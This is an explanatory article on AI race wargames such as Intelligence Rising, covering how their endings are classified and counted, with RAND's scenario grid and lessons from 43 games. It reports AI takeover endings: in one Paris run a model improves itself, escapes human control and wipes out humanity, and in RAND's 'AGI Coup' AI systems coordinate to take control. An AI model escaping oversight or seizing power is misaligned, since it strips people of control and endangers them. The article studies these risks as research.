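# How often AI race simulation games end with one dominant actor

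## AI race games and the ways they can end

An AI race game is a role-playing exercise in which people act for states, companies or AI systems that compete to build very advanced AI. It descends from the military wargame, a Prussian invention of the late 18th century. Intelligence Rising, the best-documented series of AI race games, grew out of an unstructured role-play about AI strategy that researchers from Oxford and Cambridge tried out in July 2017 (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, 2025). Think tanks and governments have since run exercises of their own. These are typically tabletop exercises, which take hours rather than days and have simple rules for deciding what happens.

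It is hard to count how often AI race games end with one dominant actor, partly because some exercises have no ending. The count also depends on whether companies or countries are treated as the actors, since a tie between two companies from the same country can also be a victory for that country.

### How a run works

In the version of Intelligence Rising that Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) describe in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, eight people play in teams: a president and a defence chief for each of the United States and China, and a chief executive and a head of AI lab for each of Alphabet and Tencent. Their games typically last four to eight turns, and each turn stands for one or two years, so a run (one complete play of the game) typically covers four to sixteen imagined years. A run takes about four to five hours of real time, according to Axios' *Seeing the future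 of AI* (2025).

Each turn begins with negotiation. Each team then commits to its actions, some of which it may keep secret, without knowing what the others have chosen. Suppose the American team publicly proposes a safety treaty and secretly orders a break-in at Tencent's lab. The facilitator, who runs the game, collects all the orders and decides their outcomes. Everyone then hears about the treaty in a "world update", but only the Americans learn how the break-in went.

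Adjudication, the procedure that settles what an action brings about, can rest on the facilitator's judgement, on dice, on a table that compares the two sides' resources, or on a "white cell" of people who only referee the game. Intelligence Rising mixes judgement and dice. A player briefing for it, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, gives each team two actions a round, at least one of them public. The facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or a 6 is a success, so a single die succeeds one time in three. If one success among three dice is enough, the chance rises to 19 in 27, about 70 per cent. Facilitators still have to use judgement, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that they differed somewhat in how they ruled on the nationalisation of a company or on how safe an advanced AI system was. Either ruling can decide who ends up ahead.

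Besides taking actions, each team assigns researchers to a technology tree, a chart of inventions in which early ones unlock later ones. Radically transformative AI (RTAI) is at the top of the tree. CSER, the Cambridge centre where much of the game was developed, defines RTAI on its *Intelligence Rising* page as AI that could bring practically irreversible change, broad enough to affect most important aspects of life and extreme enough to change how people measure progress and well-being. Teams can reach it either as a broad set of AI services or as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

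Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. A game designed to end at AGI will end earlier under the CNAS definition, perhaps while several rivals are still in the race.

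After the last turn, the facilitator holds a half-hour debrief and reveals whatever was still hidden. The players judge how well their roles met their goals and object to rulings they found wrong. The debrief is important for classifying endings because a run that looked to other players like a working treaty may turn out to contain a secret weapons programme.

### Games, crisis discussions and written scenarios

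TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a run of Intelligence Rising in Paris with twelve players, among them former government officials and AI researchers. The American team blocks all chip exports to China, the teams race, and nobody spends anything on safety research. In the game's 2027, one team deploys a model without being sure it is safe. The model improves itself, escapes human control and eventually wipes out humanity. A reader can classify this run by its ending, meaning the state of the game's world when play stops.

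In crisis exercises run by the research organisation RAND, participants play a Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises a US president on security, during an emergency involving advanced AI. A simulated National Security Advisor leads them through what the crisis means, and the exercise ends when they recommend a response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). Nobody plays China's reply, so the exercise doesn't show whether the recommendation would leave the United States dominant, defeated or bound by a treaty. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games* page, but exercises that stop at a recommendation add nothing to a count of endings.

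Written scenarios do have endings, and nobody plays them. The best-known, AI 2027, has two. Its authors wrote it period by period until they reached an ending, threw that draft away and did it again. Then they added a second branch, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful way things could end from roughly the same premises. The authors may have reasoned well in both branches, but "one in two" would describe their plan for the document, since the hopeful branch exists because they decided to write one. (The same team also runs a game, whose results are another matter.)

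### Which games could yield a frequency

Most games, even those played to an ending, have a purpose other than measurement. In 2020, the wargame researcher Elizabeth Bartels divided the games that inform policy into four types, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise. A system exploration game draws out how experts think a policy problem works and may develop. In an alternative conditions game, designers vary the circumstances to see how decisions change. An innovation game is a search for new options that break with the status quo. An evaluation game measures what the players do against a standard of good conduct.

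Alternative conditions games are the natural way to measure how often one actor ends up dominant. A designer could run the same race twenty times, ten with inspectors who can verify a treaty and ten without, and count how often one actor dominates in each set. Each set would give a rate for a known number of games under stated conditions, and the difference between the two rates would be more informative than either rate alone.

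Evaluation games also yield rates, but these measure the share of teams that met a standard of conduct. Repeated system exploration games could produce a tally of endings, which would mostly record the beliefs of the participating experts and would be useful if read that way. Innovation games are the least suited to counting endings. They are designed to elicit unusual moves, so a count of what usually happened would show how far the game fell short of that purpose.

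Intelligence Rising doesn't fit neatly into any of the four. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it primarily a teaching game, though one useful for exploring plausible futures, and Lawfare lists teaching as a separate use of wargames from exploration and analysis. Its designers also valued surprise. Avin and colleagues asked players to be realistic without being too conservative, and suggested as a rule of thumb that one action in ten should be something the player thinks has a 10 per cent chance of happening. Players who followed that rule exactly would produce a fair sample of their own expectations, but probably few did, since they were competing under time pressure.

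Older writing on gaming put little weight on numbers in general. Schwabe (1994), in *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, said that gaming is not a solution method and that a good game produces better understanding. The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, also values games for explaining choices, but it wants more analysis across games to find patterns of outcomes. Such analysis needs a common way to classify endings.

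### Five kinds of ending

The scheme below sorts endings by who holds power when the game ends, regardless of who built the technology first or whether the players liked the result.

| Ending | What must be true when play stops | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Unipolar | One actor can impose its will on all the others, even if they combine | Finishing first, or being ahead |
| Multipolar | Two or more independent actors keep enough power to resist each other | Several teams still at the table |
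| Agreed | A deal on building or using advanced AI binds the rivals and still holds | A signed text that a party is secretly breaking |
| AI takeover | AI systems hold decisive power and no human group does | An AI accident that leaves people in charge |
| Collapse or war | Major powers are fighting with the result open, or the damage is so great that nobody can direct events | A war that one side has already won |

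An ending is unipolar when one actor has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate everyone else. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) uses a similar idea. It describes superpowers racing to build AI systems that offer an overwhelming strategic advantage over all other actors, and the first of its three outcomes is one superpower that nobody can challenge. The advantage need not come from AGI. In some runs of Intelligence Rising, a team gained it through cyber power before anyone had reached RTAI. The ending is still unipolar if a state could dictate terms but chooses to be generous.

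A team can win a game without becoming dominant. Under the rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins if one of its four powers (hard, soft, cyber or budget) stays three points above the next highest team's for a full turn. A company could do that by being very rich. The lead is also measured only against the next team, whereas domination has to hold against all the others together. The other way to win is to develop AGI or the broad set of AI services safely, and two teams can do that in the same turn. So a record of who won, if someone published one, would not show how often games end with one dominant actor.

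The kinds of ending overlap, so a coder needs to check for them in a set order. The coder checks first for AI takeover, since it determines the outcome for every human actor, then for collapse or war, and then for one actor that can impose its will. If no actor can, the ending is agreed if a deal still holds and multipolar otherwise. Under this order, an agreed ending is a balance of power with a working deal.

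The Paris run ended in an AI takeover, but other disasters are harder to classify. Everyone loses Intelligence Rising if global stability falls to zero, which is a collapse, or if somebody develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures. In the second case, unsafe AI might seize power, or it might cause destruction but leave the survivors in charge. The facilitator decides which happened when narrating the last few minutes of the game.

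Some records cannot be classified. Avin and colleagues reproduce the final state of one early run, in which three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. In 2035, unemployment is 17.1 per cent, and most people are content thanks to a basic income and other social services. China is preparing a small city on Mars. Multiple sources have confirmed that AGI exists, and their confidence that it is safe ranges from 25 to 75 per cent. The summary leaves out who has the AGI, which a coder would need to know to classify the ending.

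### Cases that strain the definitions

If two American firms reach safe RTAI together, neither can overpower the other, and nobody abroad can resist them, the ending is multipolar when firms count as separate actors but an outright win for the United States when a state and its firms count as one. The same problem arises in records of real games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that more than one team often reaches RTAI on the final turn, and they call this result multipolar. They also write that players divide into blocs along state lines, with China and its technology company "effectively acting as single actor". If the teams that finish together belong to one bloc, the run could also be counted as an outright win for that bloc.

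Mergers during play can also make it hard to tell how many actors there are. When a state fully nationalises its only AI company, the two teams clearly become one actor. The American pattern in Intelligence Rising is less clear, because public-private partnerships there often let the company decide on the final deployment of RTAI while the state keeps control of the armed forces. A useful test is whether the president could seize the data centres and run them if the state and company disagreed. If so, the state is the only actor, but if the company could successfully refuse, there are two, regardless of the partnership agreement. Few written accounts of runs include that much detail, so the coder will often have to guess.

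A win by a single misaligned AI is about as unipolar as an ending can be, because one agent imposes its will on everybody. The reason to count AI takeovers separately is practical. People who ask how often one actor ends up dominant usually want to know about China, the United States or a company, and including takeovers would raise the figure by counting runs in which all of those lost. Someone interested in concentration of power as such might reasonably include them. A takeover also doesn't have to leave a single AI in control. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another written scenario, has several AI systems contending for power, so a takeover can itself be multipolar if AIs count as actors.

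A treaty can also make a unipolar ending look like an agreed one. This could happen if one power held the only RTAI and enforced a treaty guaranteeing every other state's independence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, whose facilitators came to favour guarantees of this sort, ask what would stop China from reneging if it promised to let Western states build their own RTAI and then built it first. If nothing would, the treaty is a policy of the dominant power and the ending is unipolar. If inspectors or technical limits within the AI systems could hold China to its word, the treaty constrains the leader as well and the ending is agreed.

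A game may also end because time runs out, with one side a turn ahead and its rivals still able to catch up, steal the technology or attack. Under the definitions above, this outcome is multipolar because the rivals can still resist, but one more turn might have made it unipolar or started a war. A RAND report on the economics of AGI examines a similar uncertainty outside games, namely when early leads in capability turn into durable dominance and when they bring only temporary gains. CSER notes that early versions of Intelligence Rising typically continued until RTAI emerged. That rule gives a clear stopping point, but it ends the game when the leader's advantage is newest and least tested.

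The table lists these cases and one more, in which two allied states finish at the same time. All six runs are invented, and they show how much a count can change depending only on how the runs are coded.

| Invented run | Each team is an actor | Each state is an actor, with its firms | Each bloc is an actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two American firms finish together; nobody abroad can resist them | Multipolar | Unipolar | Unipolar |
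| China nationalises its only AI firm, then dominates | Unipolar | Unipolar | Unipolar |
| Two allied states finish together; nobody else can resist them | Multipolar | Multipolar | Unipolar |
| One power holds the only RTAI and enforces a treaty it could break | Unipolar | Unipolar | Unipolar |
| A single misaligned AI seizes control | AI takeover | AI takeover | AI takeover |
| Play stops while one side leads and the others can still resist | Multipolar | Multipolar | Multipolar |
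| **Unipolar endings** | **2 of 6** | **3 of 6** | **4 of 6** |

Counting the AI as an actor adds one unipolar ending to every column. If the last run continued for another turn and its leader turned its lead into domination, that would add one more, bringing the bloc column to six out of six. A coder who instead takes the treaty at face value and treats every team as an actor finds only one unipolar ending. The same six stories therefore support any figure from one in six to six in six, without any misreporting.

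The right unit depends on the question. Counting by state suits questions about world order, and counting by company suits questions about corporate power. A percentage can be compared with others only if it is reported with its unit, its treatment of AI systems and its stopping rule.

### RAND's map of worlds after AGI

In a 2025 report for RAND, Pavel and colleagues sorted possible futures differently, with eight scenarios covering every combination of two factors. The first factor is how centralised AGI development is, with either several actors in a tight race or one actor in the lead. The second is the geopolitical result: AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, disempowers both, or never arrives because development halts. The last column of the table below gives the nearest match to each scenario among the five endings.

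| RAND scenario | Who develops AGI, and who gains | Nearest of the five endings |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several actors; the US gains | Multipolar by state; unipolar by bloc only if the lead is decisive |
| Cold War 2 | Several actors; US adversaries gain | Multipolar |
| The Wild Frontier | Several actors; both sides lose | Multipolar, close to collapse |
| The Corked Bottle | Several actors; development halts | Agreed on paper, though both powers evade the treaty |
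| The New '90s | One actor; the US gains | Unipolar |
| Authoritarian Advantage | One actor; China gains | Multipolar, unless China can dictate to a weakened US |
| The AGI Coup | One actor; both sides lose | AI takeover |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | One actor; development halts | War, or a standoff on the edge of it |

One actor leads development in four of the eight scenarios, but only The New '90s ends with a human actor that plainly dominates. This is because RAND's first axis describes how people get to AGI, while the five endings describe who holds power afterwards. A lone leader can lose control of what it builds or provoke a rival into attacking. The AGI Coup also fits imperfectly in the one-actor row, because in the story several companies race to build AGI and the systems then coordinate among themselves. Pavel and colleagues describe the result as a coalition under AGI control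 that is the dominant geopolitical actor, so they, at least, were willing to count AIs as actors.

The five endings describe where each actor finishes, but RAND's second axis measures change. "Empowers" means a relative increase in national power compared with the time before AGI. Cold War 2 therefore sits in the column where America's adversaries gain, even though the two superpowers end up roughly level, because China has risen to parity. A small gain for the United States and total American supremacy would likewise share a column. The columns are also defined from an American point of view, and there is no separate column for an outcome in which the United States and its adversaries gain in proportion at everyone else's expense. Pavel and colleagues mention that possibility but fold it into the first two columns because, they say, such gains usually favour one side.

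RAND's grid is the more convenient of the two for readers in Washington who want to know whether the United States will be better or worse off. It is poorly suited to classifying game outcomes, because the United States can end a run stronger than it began but still far from dominant, and because the label "halted" doesn't indicate who holds power after the race stops.

Neither the grid nor the table shows how often one actor comes to dominate. Pavel and colleagues chose their scenarios for impact rather than likelihood and state that they are not predictions, so having one clearly unipolar world among the eight does not imply a one-in-eight chance. Their interview guide included a question asking experts which of an earlier set of outcomes was most likely. In one of those outcomes, a single country or alliance predominates through AGI. RAND conducted 26 interviews and published the themes,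 but not a tally of the answers.

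## What 43 games of Intelligence Rising showed

Intelligence Rising would be the best series of AI race games for measuring how often one actor comes to dominate, but its designers did not publish a tally of how the games ended. In 2025 they published lessons from 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that they had run between September 2020 and July 2024. In that paper, Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the endings in words such as "often" and "few", based largely on the memories of three people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper.

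### From a three-person role-play to a structured game

Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge's CSER, tried out the original role-play in July 2017 with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. CSER says the three-person exercise "did not end well". This is the earliest ending on record, but exactly how it ended is unknown.

Over the next two years, Avin and a growing team ran the game in free form. Players could be a president, a robot maker, an advocacy group or the United Nations, and could try anything they had time for. The facilitator decided what happened, mostly based on their own view of how the world works. By early 2020 the team had held more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each, but found it difficult to identify patterns because the free format had produced so many different scenarios. They listed topics that had come up at least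 once, including secret research and international agreements, but did not report how often each occurred.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that in the free-form games, teams with neither advanced AI research nor the power to regulate it had few useful moves and seldom changed the outcome. This suggests that the two states and two companies in the structured game are the main candidates for dominance. A coalition of smaller countries can restrain the leader only if a player comes up with the idea.

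The team built the structured version at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019, revised it at a second workshop in February 2020 and began testing an online version that April. In-person games resumed in 2022, with players viewing the materials on laptops and phones. The 2025 paper pools online and in-person games. The facilitators found players more creative and less distracted by email when they shared a room, but saw no direct effect on the stories that emerged.

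Two patterns from the first few structured games also appear in the 2025 paper. In almost all of those early games, players kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the research capacity they could spare, even after earlier advances had proved risky. Cooperation on safety also often seemed necessary for everyone to do well. Avin and colleagues thought agreements were easier to reach when talks began early, when players were already inclined to cooperate, or when a major accident gave them a common threat.

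### Who played, and who remembered

Of the 43 games, 38 were for existing groups: seven think tanks or NGOs, seven university courses, six student groups, six training courses outside universities, four AI companies, three academic groups, two insurance companies and three others. These games usually had 8 to 12 players. The other five took place at effective altruism conferences and had 20 to 60 players each. Many members of the effective altruism community work on AI risk. Government is not listed as a client type, although some players may have been officials.

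In at least 25 games, more than half of the players either worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this made the games more realistic. Many players therefore also knew the standard arguments about races and unsafe AI already, and may have played towards the story they expected.

Twenty-one games took place in the United Kingdom, seven in the United States and none in China. Players from Europe and America were much more comfortable portraying Western actors than Chinese ones. This matters for one of the paper's more surprising observations, that China typically behaves more responsibly and predictably than the United States and gives safety research a high priority. The observation mainly shows how educated Westerners play China when someone hands them the part. (The facilitators themselves doubt that a confident portrayal is an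 accurate one.)

The players also changed over time. According to the dates in the paper's appendix, 27 of the 43 games took place before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The facilitators noticed that later players knew more about AI risk, and that this pushed games towards the harder problems of racing and coordination. A word like "often" covers games from both before and after the release, so endings might have become more or less common over the four years without the paper showing it.

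Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15. The total exceeds 43 because they sometimes worked together. The appendix names only one facilitator for 33 games, so in about three-quarters of the 43, only one of the three saw the ending.

After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recording the main events of the early, middle, late and final stages and rating eleven themes, such as espionage and agreements. The team has forms for 17 of the 43 games. Facilitators also wrote client reports for about a quarter of the games, which may include some of those 17. For many of the rest, they had to rely on memory, in some cases of games played about four years earlier.

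Alexander Saeri, a co-author who had not facilitated any of the games, led the effort to pool these memories. He gave each facilitator a refresher document with that person's own forms. Working alone, the facilitators then listed what decision-makers need to know, which storylines and strategies recur, and how their own views had changed. They put all the answers on a shared online board, sorted them into groups and discussed what to call each group.

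Having the facilitators write their lists before talking was a sensible way to collect lessons, because it kept the most forceful of them from setting the agenda for the others. But the results depended on which storylines the facilitators remembered, and a game that ended in nuclear war is easier to remember than one that petered out in a negotiation. None of the three questions was about how many games ended in each way.

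Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge other biases. The three facilitators are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they had shared lessons for years, so their recollections are not independent. They also accept that, as designers who run their own game, they push its stories in particular directions, both explicitly and implicitly. This is probably the most serious bias for endings, because the facilitator largely narrates the last events of a game. A facilitator who expects races to end badly could narrate bad endings, remember them and report them as a pattern.

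### What the facilitators report about endings

The table matches the facilitators' wording to the five kinds of ending. It splits unipolar endings by how the winner came to dominate, because the paper treats the two routes very differently.

| Ending | What the facilitators describe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Multipolar | More than one team reaches RTAI on the final turn | "Often" |
| Unipolar, through cyber power | A team gains a decisive strategic advantage before anyone has RTAI | "Not frequent" |
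| Unipolar, through RTAI | One RTAI system becomes dominant | No frequency |
| Agreed | Rivals agree to slow RTAI or develop it jointly | "Few" games, and usually somebody defects; no frequency for deals that held |
| AI takeover | A team deploys an unsafe system and the story goes badly | No frequency |
| Collapse or war | The runner-up attacks the leader, or someone uses nuclear weapons | Attacks in "quite a few" games, nuclear use in "a few"; no frequency for games that ended this way |

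The most important gap is in the third row, where the paper gives no frequency, even in words, for games that ended with one dominant RTAI system. At least some games seem to have ended this way, since the facilitators write about games in which China "wins" and say they have grown more accepting of that result, especially if an agreement protects the autonomy of Western states. They also discuss what to do when only one system prevails. The paper reports that one route to dominance is uncommon, but not how often one actor ends up dominant overall.

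The facilitators label the multipolar pattern "winners take all rather than winner takes all". In their example, a breakthrough in basic research becomes public, and several technology companies then put their researchers to work on RTAI and finish together. The breakthrough may come from a team that had already been working on it, or the facilitator may introduce it as an independent discovery and so help to produce the tie. The paper doesn't give the number of ties that began this second way.

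Theft is another likely source of ties. The facilitators report that, late in the game, it is surprisingly common for one bloc to lead in cyber power while the other leads in AI research. The bloc with the better hackers can then steal the other's secrets, sometimes on the final turn, even when the company and state under attack have pooled their defences. Cyber power can win a game outright, but it more often lets one side copy what the other has built. That would help to explain why shared finishes are more common than early cyber victories.

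After a shared finish, each team that reached RTAI makes a separate roll to determine whether its system is safe. If any system is unsafe, the final story "does not go well". With two teams, if each system had a 70 per cent chance of being safe, both would be safe only 49 per cent of the time. Some of the games covered by the word "often" must have been multipolar for only a few minutes before an unsafe system led to an AI takeover or a collapse. The facilitators do not report the results of these rolls, so the number of such games is unknown.

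"Often" is also vague because it could mean 15 games or 35, and it could refer to all 43 games or only to those in which somebody reached RTAI.

### Attacks on the leader

In quite a few games, the team or bloc in second place attacks the front-runner to stop it from reaching RTAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a typical case in which China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is close to RTAI and launch a joint cyber operation. The attack either halts Alphabet's project or puts them in a position to steal it. The facilitators think the runner-up feels justified because it sees a rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence, at least when no treaty guarantees its autonomy.

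The attacks are evidence that leading the race does not easily turn into dominating the world. A team can be ahead on the technology tree with two turns left and still end up with nothing, or share the winning technology with whoever stole it. The attacks don't rule out dominance, since an attack can fail and leave the leader stronger than before, and the paper doesn't record how they turned out.

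Open warfare makes outcomes worse in every case the facilitators recall. It destroys data centres, deprives the world of researchers and safety work, and gives any actor close to RTAI a reason to rush its deployment. Players used nuclear weapons in a few games. Under the five-way scheme, such a game might count as a collapse or as a unipolar ending with a ruined loser, depending on who could still give orders afterwards.

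The paper gives few fractions for gameplay, but one concerns Taiwan. In around a third of "the most recent games", access to advanced chips was the main reason for China's actions towards the island, and the Chinese military went on to seize the factories of TSMC, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. This fraction is hard to use because the facilitators do not define which games were recent. They regard Taiwan as important but seldom decisive. Losing the factories slowed Western AI research without stopping it, and China gained computing power only if it could restart production.

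### Why agreements recur but rarely decide the ending

The paper's abstract lists the emergence of international agreements among its "key recurring gameplay themes", while its table of recurring features mentions "the few games" that had an agreement to slow RTAI or develop it jointly. Both can be true because teams in a race can agree on matters short of RTAI itself, such as joint safety research or a ban on some use of AI. The facilitators' forms had a theme for agreements of any kind between states or companies, so a game could score highly on that theme and still end with everyone racing.

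In the table's example of deception, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until all the safety research is complete, but carries on in secret. A record of that game's public events would show an agreement, even though the game ended in a race. The facilitators report that most actors in most games behave this way, using underhand tactics in private while publicly calling out bad behaviour by others.

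When players portray the American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the race often leads to negotiations near the end of the game. The two states usually fail to find terms that satisfy both, and when they do sign a hurried deal, defections often lead to cyber attacks or fighting in the final minutes. The facilitators think the best results come from trust that players have built over several years of game time and from treaties with strict verification.

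In the few games with a deal on RTAI itself, the facilitators sometimes asked each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. They also told it how easy cheating would be, given the effort that the parties had put into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Asking players privately about cheating invites them to think about it, so some of those teams might have kept their word if nobody had asked. But a real government that signs such a treaty will have advisers who raise the option.

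The table is therefore a better source than the abstract for counting agreed endings. Few games had a deal to slow or share RTAI, and probably fewer had one that still held at the end, though that number may not be zero. The facilitators are somewhat optimistic because of "a handful of games" which suggested that humanity might manage to coordinate, but they don't say that those games ended with a binding treaty in force.

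Another passage is harder to reconcile with the table. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that pausing development before AGI, or an equivalent set of AI services, frequently improves the outcome and has often prevented catastrophe in their games, though they concede that a pause may be less realistic. If few games had any agreement to slow down, pauses cannot often have prevented catastrophe, unless teams sometimes paused on their own. The most likely explanation is that "often" refers only to games in which players tried a pause. If so, other frequency words in the paper, including the "often" for shared finishes, could also refer to only some of the games.

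### No team waited

In the facilitators' one result that amounts to a count, no team that was ready to deploy RTAI ever delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost all games. That is zero out of at most 43 games, since a few finished before anyone had RTAI.

This is consistent with the passage about pauses, because those pauses came before anyone had finished an RTAI system. It is still striking, given that many of the players cared about AI safety in real life and that in almost every game at least one team championed it. Players representing companies spent a lot of time persuading governments that the danger was real, but near the end they cut corners on safety, either ignoring it until the last moment or trying to get governments to pay for it.

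Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute the decision to deploy RTAI to the race. A team that holds back may lose everything to a rival that doesn't, and the rival might deploy something less safe. This explanation fits, but the game's ending could also explain the decision. A team that reaches RTAI on the final turn has no later chance to deploy it, and the players won't be hurt by anything that happens to their characters afterwards. Playing several more turns after the first team reaches RTAI would help to separate the two explanations.

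The facilitators report that in virtually all of the race patterns they describe, a dice roll decided humanity's fate. Even when teams kept an agreement to wait for safe RTAI, the game typically ended with such a roll. How often AI takeover happened must therefore have depended heavily on luck and on how much safety research the teams had done, and less on last-minute caution.

### One company capturing the future

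Players often objected to one route to dominance, in which a company becomes so rich that it can "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues offer two explanations. The players may have understood markets well enough to see that no company could get that far. Or they may have had trouble imagining something so foreign to their experience, even though the East India Company achieved comparable dominance in the 18th century.

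One argument that the players were realistic is that states have armies and courts. A Chinese company is unlikely to dominate on its own, because in the games it usually acts together with its government. American companies have more freedom, but one that tried to rule the world would first have to deal with the US government and its armed forces.

Other observations in the same paper support the charge of limited imagination. In the games, the American companies' research capacity and cash grow to match or exceed what the government can spend on AI. The companies often keep the final decision about deploying RTAI, and their wealth and public standing seem to protect them from a forced takeover. Such a company does not need to defeat the army if it has something the army depends on.

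The East India Company doesn't fully fit either explanation. It had its own army and governed much of India, which shows that a company can hold the kind of power that players found implausible. But it ruled under a charter from the British state, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858. It is therefore better evidence that a company can dominate foreigners than that it can dominate its own government.

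Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed the topic under common misconceptions about AI futures, which suggests that they lean towards explaining the players' resistance as a failure of imagination. They present no evidence to settle the matter. It would help to know, for instance, whether players from business resisted the idea as strongly as players from AI research did. The resistance is a problem for a count of endings under either explanation. If players object whenever a company starts to pull away, and states then act on the objection, company victories will be rare partly because the players had decided in advance that they should be.

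### Plays and records since the paper

The 43 games exclude some that were played in the same period. In 2023 the team added a "policy tree", a mechanism that reflects recent research on how to govern frontier AI. To keep the rules comparable across the sample, Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out every game that used it. But agreements perhaps had the best chance in those games, because the policy tree gave players worked-out policies, while players of the older version struggled to think of effective regulation. The team has not published how the excluded games ended.

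Press reports add detail about single sessions and the facilitators' views, but no statistics. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, from March 2025, Gruetzemacher said the party in power in the United States was one of the biggest variables, and called the race "very sensitive" to changes there. This fits the paper's account of elections during play. When the American presidency passes from a Democrat to a Republican, other states can no longer rely on earlier commitments, and the outcome tends to be bad for the world. How bad it is varies with who plays the new president. The facilitators also found that even American players had trouble switching from playing one party's president to playing the other's.

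Axios also reported that governments that see themselves falling behind "sometimes" turn to military action. In the paper's table, the runner-up attacks in "quite a few" games. Both can be true because the table includes cyber attacks, but reading only one could give a very different idea of how often races turn violent.

The fullest public account of a later game is TIME's August 2025 article on the Paris session, which ended in an AI takeover. It covers a single game, but the decision to deploy despite doubts about safety is consistent with the earlier games, in which no team held back. The article also shows how closely a facilitator can be involved in the ending. Partway through, Gruetzemacher, the moderator, warned the players that without safety research a catastrophe was a matter of when, not if, and suggested that the world might stand a chance if they worked together. They kept racing,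 which is somewhat more telling because he had urged them to cooperate. But he was also running a game meant, he told TIME, to give players "a more visceral sense" of how fast things can go wrong, and an ending in which everyone dies serves that purpose better than a stable balance of power. TIME's reporter adds that the designers built their own expectation of dangerous AI within a few years into the rules.

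More games are probably taking place. According to the Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay* entry, the charity that runs Intelligence Rising had an income of £306,497 in the year to 5 April 2025 and spent £220,105. The team has been training new facilitators since 2023 and hopes to publish their experiences. Reports from people who did not design the game would be a useful check on the original three.

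A study of the participants has been planned for some time, but neither it nor a dataset of endings appears to have been published. CSER describes surveys before and after play and observation during games, and promises a series of academic publications "shortly". Gruetzemacher and colleagues also mention separate research with surveys and interviews. The study is mainly about how the game changes players' beliefs, so it may not include a tally of endings.

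The 17 forms are a better source, because each has a written account of how the game ended. Two people who had not run the games could read the forms, sort the endings independently and publish the result within a few weeks. That would give the first real count for Intelligence Rising, but the forms for the other 26 games are missing. If the readers found five unipolar endings among the 17, the share across all 43 could be anywhere from 12 to 72 per cent, because any number of the other 26 games could also have ended that way. To narrow that range, the facilitators would have to reconstruct the remaining games from client reports and memory, or show that the games with forms were typical of the rest.

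## How rules, turn length and starting positions shape the endings

Even a complete tally of Intelligence Rising's endings would partly reflect its rules. The facilitators report that teams often reach RTAI together, and some of these ties result from the length of a turn rather than from what the players believe about AI races. The scoring, the starting positions and the facilitator's rulings also make some endings more likely than others.

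### What counts as winning

Under the rules in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a team wins by keeping one of its powers three points ahead for a full turn or by developing RTAI safely. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or anyone develops unsafe RTAI.

A treaty does not count as a win in itself. A team that agrees to stop short of RTAI, and keeps to the agreement, gives up one of its two ways to win. The other is to build a large lead in some form of power, which its treaty partners would probably see as a threat. A treaty to develop RTAI jointly fits the scoring better, since the partners could all share in a safe system. The rules therefore discourage teams from agreeing to a lasting halt.

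Some players clearly take the scoring into account, even though the designers also ask them to act as their characters would. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that states often try to accumulate soft, hard or cyber power because these are win conditions, and that large gaps in hard or cyber power make the end of the game less stable. Some of the late conflict in their games may therefore come from how the game defines victory.

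The requirement to hold a lead for a full turn makes unipolar endings less likely. If China opens a three-point lead in cyber power, the United States and Alphabet each have two actions over the next turn to catch up or attack. A lead that first appears on the last turn comes too late to count. Cyber victories before RTAI are infrequent, and there would probably be more of them if a three-point lead won the game immediately.

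Global stability starts at 7 out of 10. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, it drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because nobody has dealt with the harm from new AI products or because the United States and China have been attacking each other. At that rate it would reach zero around the sixth turn. According to the briefing, a game lasts four to six turns, so a group that stops after four could record a multipolar ending when two more turns would have led to a collapse.

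### Why long turns produce ties

Each turn represents about two years, since US elections take place every two turns, or four years. The facilitator resolves all the actions in a turn together, so two teams that reach RTAI in the same turn tie, even if one would have been 20 months ahead in a real race.

A simple calculation gives an idea of how much this matters. It is an illustration and not the game's own finishing rule. Suppose two equal teams are each one successful roll away from RTAI. Each finishes in a given turn with chance p, independently of the other, and the race stops as soon as anyone finishes. Both finish in the same turn with chance p², and at least one finishes with chance 2p − p². If nobody finishes, they try again next turn under the same conditions. The chance that the first finish is a tie is therefore

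p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

If two teams each roll three dice per round and need at least one 5 or 6 to finish, each team has a 19/27 chance of finishing in a given round, and 54 per cent of first finishes are ties.

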